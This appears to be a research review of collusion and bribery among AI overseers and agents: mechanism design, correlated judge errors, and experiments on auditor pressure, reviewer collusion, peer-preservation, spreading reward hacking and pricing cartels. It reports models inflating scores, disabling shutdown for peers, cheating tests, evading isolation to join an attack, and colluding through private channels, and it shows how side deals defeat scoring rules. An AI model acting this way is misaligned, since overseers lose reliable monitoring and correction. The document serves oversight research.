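A designer could choose from many combinations of tests, interviews and rewards. The revelation principle, a standard result in economics that Bergemann and colleagues extend to such agents, lets the designer consider only direct rules, under which agents describe themselves honestly and then follow instructions. A direct rule can produce any equilibrium outcome of another rule, because it gives each agent, in return for honesty, whatever its best strategy would have earned under the original rule.

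The instructions must be ones the agent can carry out, and the agent must not gain by lying, disobeying, or doing both. Otherwise an agent might pretend to be weak to get a loose limit, then use its full ability to do something dangerous.

Under the principle, if no direct rule can produce a certain outcome, a more elaborate series of tests and interviews cannot either. The principle does not imply that agents are honest or that a good outcome is possible.

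### Scoring agents against each other

A designer who cannot check the truth can score each agent's report against the other agents' reports. A Schelling game does this by paying agents when their reports agree. Bergemann and colleagues' mechanism instead pays each agent according to how well its report predicts the others' reports.

In their example, two agents must each act or wait. The situation is equally likely to be good or bad. The human wants both agents to act if it is good and both to wait if it is bad, but the agents always prefer to act. If the situation is good, both see a high signal. If it is bad, one agent, equally likely to be either, sees a low signal and the other sees a high one. An agent with a low signal therefore knows that the other's is high, while an agent with a high signal knows only that the other's is high with probability two-thirds.

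Both agents report their signals. The rule tells them to act if both reports are high and to wait otherwise, and forbids anything else. It also deducts whatever an agent gains from acting, so only a score remains (here multiplied by nine to avoid fractions):

| One agent's report | The other reports high | The other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 1 |
| Low | 9 | −9 |

A low report is in effect a confident prediction that the other agent will report high, so it earns a lot if right and loses a lot if wrong. An agent with a low signal gets 9 for reporting it and 7 for lying. An agent with a high signal averages 5 for reporting it (two-thirds of 7 plus one-third of 1) and 3 for lying. If each agent expects the other to tell the truth, each does best by telling the truth too, and the human gets the right decision every time.

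Bergemann and colleagues prove that scores of this kind can produce any feasible outcome if different types of agent hold different beliefs about the others and rewards can be as large as necessary. If a lie could earn an agent 1 in some other way, multiplying the scores in the table by one half would still leave them large enough to deter it. But if the two types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the multiplier would have to be more than 1,000 times as large. Such rewards may cost no money if they are only numbers used in training. The designer also has to know what each type of agent believes.

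The paper cites an experiment by Qiu, Carroll and Allen that avoids this last requirement by having a separate AI model estimate how well one answer predicts another. Training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive.

### Side deals

These results do not cover side deals, because the paper's equilibria rule out only the gains an agent could make alone. Two agents may still gain by changing their behaviour together. A footnote leaves deterring collusion among agents to future work.

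The scores in the table are vulnerable to such a deal. Suppose the situation is bad, and one agent has a low signal and the other a high one. Honest reports earn them 9 and 1. If both report high, they earn 7 each, so the first agent loses 2 and the second gains 6. Any side payment between 2 and 6 from the second agent to the first leaves both better off, and both then act when they should have waited. If they agreed in advance always to report high, each would earn 7, compared with an average of 6 for honesty. Scaling up all the scores does not help, because the gain from the deal grows in the same proportion.

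A second method makes the agents compete by tying their rewards to the difference between their actions. Suppose the right action is 50, but one agent prefers 53 and the other 49. The designer knows only that the second agent's bias is always a third of the first's and in the opposite direction. The designer can work out the size of both biases from the difference between the agents' actions, and sets the rewards to cancel them. In equilibrium the agents choose 50.2 and 49.8, and the designer can bring both actions as close to 50 as it likes.

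This method has the same weakness. If both agents add 1 to their actions, the difference between the actions stays the same, and so do the rewards. Measured as in the paper, by squared distance from each agent's preferred action, the first agent gains 4.6 and the second loses 2.6. A side payment of between 2.6 and 4.6 from the first agent to the second would leave both better off.

Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak overseer that sets the rewards of a stronger agent. The overseer can tell how biased the agent is, but may be biased itself. If an overseer with a bias of 0.1 can choose the rewards freely, the agent will behave as if its own bias were 0.1. That is an improvement if the agent's bias was 0.3, but not if it was zero. The designer can do better by offering the overseer a menu of reward schedules, each suited to one level of agent bias. Choosing the wrong schedule sometimes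 leads the agent to take an extreme action that the overseer also dislikes, so the overseer chooses the right one. This works even if the designer knows only an upper limit on the overseer's bias. But this overseer cares only about the agent's action, so the agent cannot bribe it.

All three methods work without knowledge of the agents' exact preferences, but the designer must instead know the agents' beliefs, how their biases are related, or how large the bias can be. The paper does not estimate these for any real model. Random hidden incentives might make side deals harder to arrange, but von Negenborn and Pollrich proved their result for one overseer and one agent, not for a panel.

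### Why several copies may be one overseer

Five copies of a model that see the same evidence under the same instructions will tend to give the same answer. Suppose a misleading document fools the model 10% of the time. It would fool a majority of five independent overseers less than 1% of the time, but if the copies always agree, it would fool the panel 10% of the time.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Any measure of how similar two models' mistakes are must allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond 82%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* refines this measure by checking whether the models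 give the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

In the same study, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). So even without a bribe, an overseer may be lenient towards an agent that resembles it.

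On one set of multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More recent studies convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent overseers. If n overseers have an average error correlation of ρ, that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ, however many overseers the panel has. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to several panels that included newer models.

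| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

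In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. The questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. The same formula gave 5.8 for the human annotators.

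In Hossain and colleagues' study, choosing models from different developers did little to reduce the overlap in their errors. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap more, but the mixed panel of eleven was less accurate than a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. It reached the right decision 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel.

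However, two reviews by the same model find partly different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. The errors found overlapped by 52% between two reviews by the same model, and by 37% to 46% between reviews by different models. Together, a review by the model that had written the material and one by another model caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so its advantage may have come from the other model being better at finding errors, rather than from using two different models.

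These studies measure honest mistakes, and none tests whether models that share errors also respond alike to bribes. If copies respond alike, bribery could be harder or easier. The P + epsilon attack might fail against copies that expect each other to make the same choice, as superrational voters do. But Chainlink's design relies on at least one overseer refusing the bribe. If one copy would accept an offer, the rest might too, and nobody would report it.

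### Adapting measures against human collusion

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups and look for an AI counterpart to each.

| Measure among people | Counterpart for AI agents | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, bans and prison | Negative rewards, loss of tools, exclusion | It may be unclear which agent is responsible |
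| Leniency and rewards for informers | Immunity for the first agent to report, agents that watch for collusion | Agents may make false reports |
| Monitoring and audits | Full logs, AI overseers, random audits | Agents may learn to avoid detection |
| Market rules that hinder collusion | Less communication, more varied models | The same limits hinder useful cooperation |
| Governance, such as staff rotation | Separate oversight teams, rotation of models, a shutdown switch | AI overseers may themselves collude |

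Penalties have reduced collusion in simulations. Idowu and colleagues cite one in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high, and a penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated the collusion. But the programs learned from a formula that included the penalty, so it was bound to affect them. An AI overseer that has finished its training may not respond to a fine in the same way.

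Outside a simulation, someone also has to decide whom to penalize. When several agents coordinate without an explicit agreement, investigators may not be able to trace the result to one agent or one part of its training. Agents with similar training may act alike without colluding, as Kohli's nine models did when they all got the same questions wrong.

AI agents can also change identity easily. If a platform bans a model, its developer could alter 1% of the model's parameters and release it under a new name. This weakens any penalty that depends on reputation or future work. A deposit is less vulnerable because the money is set aside before the overseer lies, though someone must still be able to seize it.

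Leniency for companies that report their own cartels has a strong record. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. But an AI agent may have nothing to confess if it learned to collude without any internal representation of what it was doing. Its report may also be hard to verify, since it may have no documents or emails to show. If the reward for reporting is too high, agents could collude and then take turns informing on each other.

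Idowu and colleagues recommend using different models and rotating overseers to make stable cooperation harder. They describe their analysis as mainly conceptual and have not tested the full set of measures. The measurements of shared errors suggest that switching to a model from another developer may not be enough, and that replacing one copy of a model with another changes even less. The Cooperative AI Foundation's research agenda lists a need for tools that trace failures to particular agents, so how to determine which agent to penalize is still an open question.

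## Experiments on collusion among AI agents

No published experiment appears to have offered an AI overseer a payment of its own for a lenient verdict, so nobody knows how large a bribe would sway one. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) describes research on how language models respond to inducements as scarce. Researchers have tested whether an AI auditor becomes more lenient when someone hints at a job for the person it works for, and whether AI reviewers waive a rule for each other when their official reward favours approval. In most other experiments, the colluding agents are not overseers.

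### A job offer for the auditor

Wang's own experiment comes closest to a bribe. Nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each acted as assistant to a fictional auditor. In one of six cases, a manufacturer had set aside $850,000 to cover customers who might not pay, but the audit team expected it to set aside $1.95 million. Management gave two reasons for the gap, each accounting for $550,000, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million. Across the six cases, the models reached the supported figure in 371 of 432 attempts.

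Wang continued from those 371 attempts with a message to Lee that disputed the figure but gave no new evidence. The sender was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, or the client's chief financial officer, and wanted either a higher or a lower estimate. Some messages added a hint, in which the partner mentioned the next round of promotions or the client mentioned a job opening, and said that Lee would have a good chance if the audit went well. For comparison, other messages replaced the hint with a harmless sentence about a meeting room or an office move.

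When the partner asked for a lower estimate, which would have suited the client, the models gave one in 53 of 742 trials with the harmless sentence and in 2 of 742 with the hint. Most of the 53 came from one small model, Gemma 4 31B, which complied almost every time. The GPT-6 and Claude models rarely lowered their estimates in either version.

The models could also refer the matter to someone more senior. They did so in 611 of 742 trials when the client hinted at a job, compared with 40 when the client mentioned the office move. The models behaved alike when the hint came from the client, but not when it came from the partner. In that case, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never referred it, while the three GPT-6 models did so 72% of the time. Wang points out that the profession's ethics code explicitly treats a client's job offer as a threat to independence, but leaves auditors to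 decide whether to report a superior's hint about promotion.

If the bribe comes from outside, this is encouraging for designs like Chainlink's, which depend on at least one overseer reporting it. It is weaker evidence that AI overseers cannot be bought, because the job would have gone to Lee and the model stood to gain nothing. The hints were also mild and resembled a textbook ethics problem.

The GPT-6 and Claude models sometimes raised their estimates under pressure, although nobody offered them anything or gave them a reason. They did so in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure and in 19% when a colleague did, compared with 4% when a message only asked them to confirm their answer. A higher estimate is the cautious choice in an audit, but someone could exploit this tendency to get a panel to reject a rival's honest work.

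An interested party may not need to bribe an AI overseer that will believe whatever they say. Wang cites a study in which an AI agent screening sales leads nearly always accepted a sales representative's claims when they contradicted the company's records. In another study Wang cites, models that reported to an executive recommended cutting investment more often when the executive's bonus depended on current earnings, even though the money was for the executive and not for the model.

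### Reviewers that approve each other's work

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied AI reviewers that had got into the habit of waiving a rule for each other. Two agents each checked a piece of code for bugs, exchanged evidence, and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rule allowed them to accept only after reading the other's complete log. But the logs were at least 2,000 characters long, and the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything.

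The agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict on the other's work. The work was usually sound, so accepting it usually earned the points. Cahyono counts a round as collusive if both agents accepted. Nobody told them to collude, and the points were an official reward, not a side payment. Shi, Zhang and Yang, who designed the task, had found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to collude, while in others one agent quietly relaxed the rule.

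Cahyono tested what would stop collusion between agents once it had become a habit. For each of three models, he let 15 pairs play until they had colluded twice, saved their records, and restarted each pair from that point under different conditions.

| Share of later rounds in which both agents accepted | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
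| Rewards stop, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent is new, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent is new, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lose their memory, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Other pairs, which never received a reward, never colluded. The reward was therefore necessary to start the habit but not to maintain it.

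The penalty may have been too small to test deterrence properly. A correct acceptance earned 10 points and the penalty took 10 away, so accepting sound work left an agent no worse off than rejecting it. Even so, the message that named the violation reduced collusion much more than the unexplained penalty did, although only GPT-6 Luna came close to stopping. Cahyono also cites a study in which collusion fell when agents put up deposits that they lost if caught. Those agents acted through robots or simulated bodies and did not review each other's work.

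Replacing one of the two agents stopped collusion only while there was no reward. The newcomer always rejected, so the pair never colluded, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When rewards continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents with one newcomer were colluding again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different developer.

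Cahyono's results suggest that rotating overseers, as Idowu and colleagues recommended, may fail if only one is replaced at a time, the others keep their memories and the incentive remains. Deleting part of a model's memory ended collusion in only one of the nine combinations of model and deleted part, when GPT-6 Luna lost its past messages.

Whether these agents were corrupt is debatable. Cahyono acknowledges that accepting a summary is a reasonable response to a rule that nobody can follow. He also ran a version of the experiment in which the agents could send complete logs and one agent's work contained planted faults. The other agent, despite its record of collusion, accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The agents had been skipping a required check, but there is no sign that they would knowingly have approved bad work.

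### Leniency and cheating without payment

An overseer may also have its own reasons for protecting the agent it judges. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments in which one model could protect another from shutdown. In one scenario, a model marks another model's work, knowing that the company will shut down any agent that scores below 80. An honest mark would fall below that threshold. Every model the researchers tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected other models in at least some way, for example by introducing errors or disabling the shutdown process. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the methods.

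Nobody paid the models or told them to do this. The overseer misbehaves, but it may do so alone, since the other model need not ask for anything. This is more like an overseer having a stake in the outcome than like bribery. The researchers also told the evaluating model how well the two had worked together before. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, reports that they gave this as a trust score, 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Tirole's advice to keep overseers and agents from getting to know each other may therefore be worth testing on AI models.

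Misconduct can also spread between agents that have made no deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution failed it. The instructions required agents to report such a fault and forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

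When the GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's previous work, in which a program marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents whose record showed an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. There was no payment, and the rule against cheating stayed in every agent's instructions. The program, which served as the overseer, accepted the cheats by mistake rather than through collusion.

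A stricter overseer did not fully stop agents from copying cheats. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. One explanation is that the record showed agents how to cheat, as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed, because it contained working code that passed the faulty test.

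Warnings from honest teammates sharply reduced cheating if nobody had accepted the cheat yet. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

When the record showed one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when the record showed an accepted cheat. This ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

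These results affect how much a briber could profit, relative to the cost of the bribe. If other agents can see a panel's decisions, one false approval can lead many of them to misbehave in the same way. Someone who profits from all those agents could afford a larger bribe than the first job alone would justify.

Agents have also worked together outside planned experiments on collusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were not overseers, but some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

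### Private channels

Agents that can talk in private can arrange favours that nobody else sees. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do so in cooperative tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving hospital patients. Each task has a score for the whole team, so the researchers can measure collusion by how much it lowers that score. If the best possible joint score is 100 and the team gets 80, the team's regret is 20.

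To see who benefits, they also calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. If the two agents with a private channel could each have gained 2 and the others could each have gained 7, the pair has an advantage of 5, because its choices were closer to the best available than the others' choices were.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a control group in which all agents used one public channel. They tested 19 models, first without any instruction to collude and then with an instruction to maximize the pair's combined reward. GPT-5.4 rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

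| Compared with the control group | No instruction to collude | Instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The evidence of collusion among uninstructed agents is weak. If the private channel made no difference, the pair's advantage would still rise by chance in nine or ten of the 19 models. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which could help them even if they were not trying to hide anything. The evidence of collusion is much clearer when the agents are given the instruction.

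The ratings were poor predictors of who gained an advantage. Across the 19 models, higher ratings were associated with slightly smaller advantages, and some pairs planned to collude in their messages but then chose ordinary actions. An overseer that reads only the messages could therefore accuse pairs that did no harm and miss pairs that did.

None of these agents was an overseer, and none received a side payment, but the hospital task has some bearing on which agents an attacker would want to corrupt. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of agents to sabotage the team. When the pair included the agent that distributed supplies, the team's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation. Pairs of ordinary departments did less damage. When some agents control what the others need, it matters which agents an attacker corrupts, as well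 as how many.

Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion in the tests. Checking claims addresses the problem of agents making a falsehood more believable by repeating it, which analyses of bribery tend to leave out. In the meeting task, agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away all week, and belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it.

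### Accepting an unfair advantage

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents the private channel, but a corrupt overseer has to choose to accept an offer. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied that choice in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They offered players in competitive games either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints to share with that player. They told players that the advantage was secret and unfair to the others, and let them refuse.

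Ten of the twelve models accepted both advantages at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the wording of the offer, and in a separate test they offered fair tools that every player could use.

| Share of offers accepted | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channel, described as unfair | 100% | 0% | 0% |
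| Private channel, described neutrally | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Private channel, with ethical concerns raised | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret hints, described as unfair | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret hints, described neutrally | 100% | 90% | 49% |
| Secret hints, with ethical concerns raised | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fair tools for every player | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The neutral version still described the advantage as private and exclusive. It left out only the statement that the advantage was unfair and the language about working against others. The more recent models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also responded differently depending on the wording.

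There was no payment, and the players were not overseers, but the results suggest a weakness in Wang's test. A person offering a bribe doesn't have to call it one. For example, a developer could offer an AI overseer extra computing time or a useful tool without mentioning any report. A model that refers a crude job offer to its superiors might accept such an offer.

All the players had been told to maximize their points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the private channel. The eight open-weight models behaved as before.

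An alliance also required the other player to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every unfair offer, but it often picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 30% of GPT-4.1's private channels and 3% of its secret hints took effect. A mixed panel might benefit in the same way if its corrupt members cannot tell which others would refuse.

### Prices, monitoring and sanctions

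Researchers have mostly studied collusion between AI agents in markets. The agents in the following experiments were sellers, not overseers, and they received no side payments and no instructions to collude. But the experiments test remedies that the designer of a panel of overseers might consider.

High prices are only indirect evidence of collusion. As *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out, a cartel holds together because its members would punish anyone who undercut them, and prices alone cannot show whether undercutting would be punished. Two agents might charge too much simply because neither has tried a lower price.

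With that caution, collusion seems to depend on the number of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models that valued future profits kept prices 22% above the competitive level. Prices were 36% above that level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion also failed when a language model faced a simpler program that learned by trial and error. But in Cahyono's experiment, language models from different developers easily resumed colluding, so using models from different developers may not make a panel varied enough to prevent collusion.

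*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests whether agents behave better when they know someone is watching. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.93. The last column gives the agents' extra profit as a share of what a perfect cartel would have gained, with 95% confidence intervals.

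| Condition | Average price | Share of the cartel's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximize profit | $1.67 | 44% (31–58%) |
| Warning that behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 28% (10–46%) |
| Warning that thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 44% (21–67%) |
| Warning about both | $1.57 | 28% (13–43%) |
| Fines from an AI "warden" | $1.64 | 39% (18–61%) |

The intervals overlap so much that the warnings may have had no effect. The warden, another copy of the same model, set the fines itself, and they were only a few percent of profits. A direct instruction not to collude raised prices to $1.90 and lowered profits, apparently because it made the small model worse at pricing. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

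Stronger forms of oversight also had different effects on different models. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had pairs of agents set prices under a regulator that recorded their decisions, asked them to revise a price once, or vetoed the price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Requests for revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3 and pushed its prices below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three, and in its notes it treated the regulator's limit as a line to stay just below. A designer who tested oversight on one model could therefore choose the wrong method for another.

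Sanctions were much more effective in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*. Pairs of agents sold several products and decided how much of each to produce. They could collude by dividing the market so that each agent dominated some of the products. The researchers compared a market without rules, one in which the agents' instructions prohibited collusion, and one with enforced sanctions. In the third, a program checked the public results for signs of coordination and applied penalties from a published list.

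Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of the 90 with sanctions. The written prohibition made no reliable difference. The results may differ from those with the AI warden because the markets and models were different, but the methods also differed. The warden set fines at its own discretion, while the agents in this market could read the consequences of each violation in advance.

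These sanctions came from outside the colluding group, and deposits also need outside enforcement to deter bribery. The agents could not pay or influence the program that enforced the rules. The experiment therefore supports using an incorruptible enforcer, but it does not test what would happen if the enforcer were another AI model that the agents could make a deal with.
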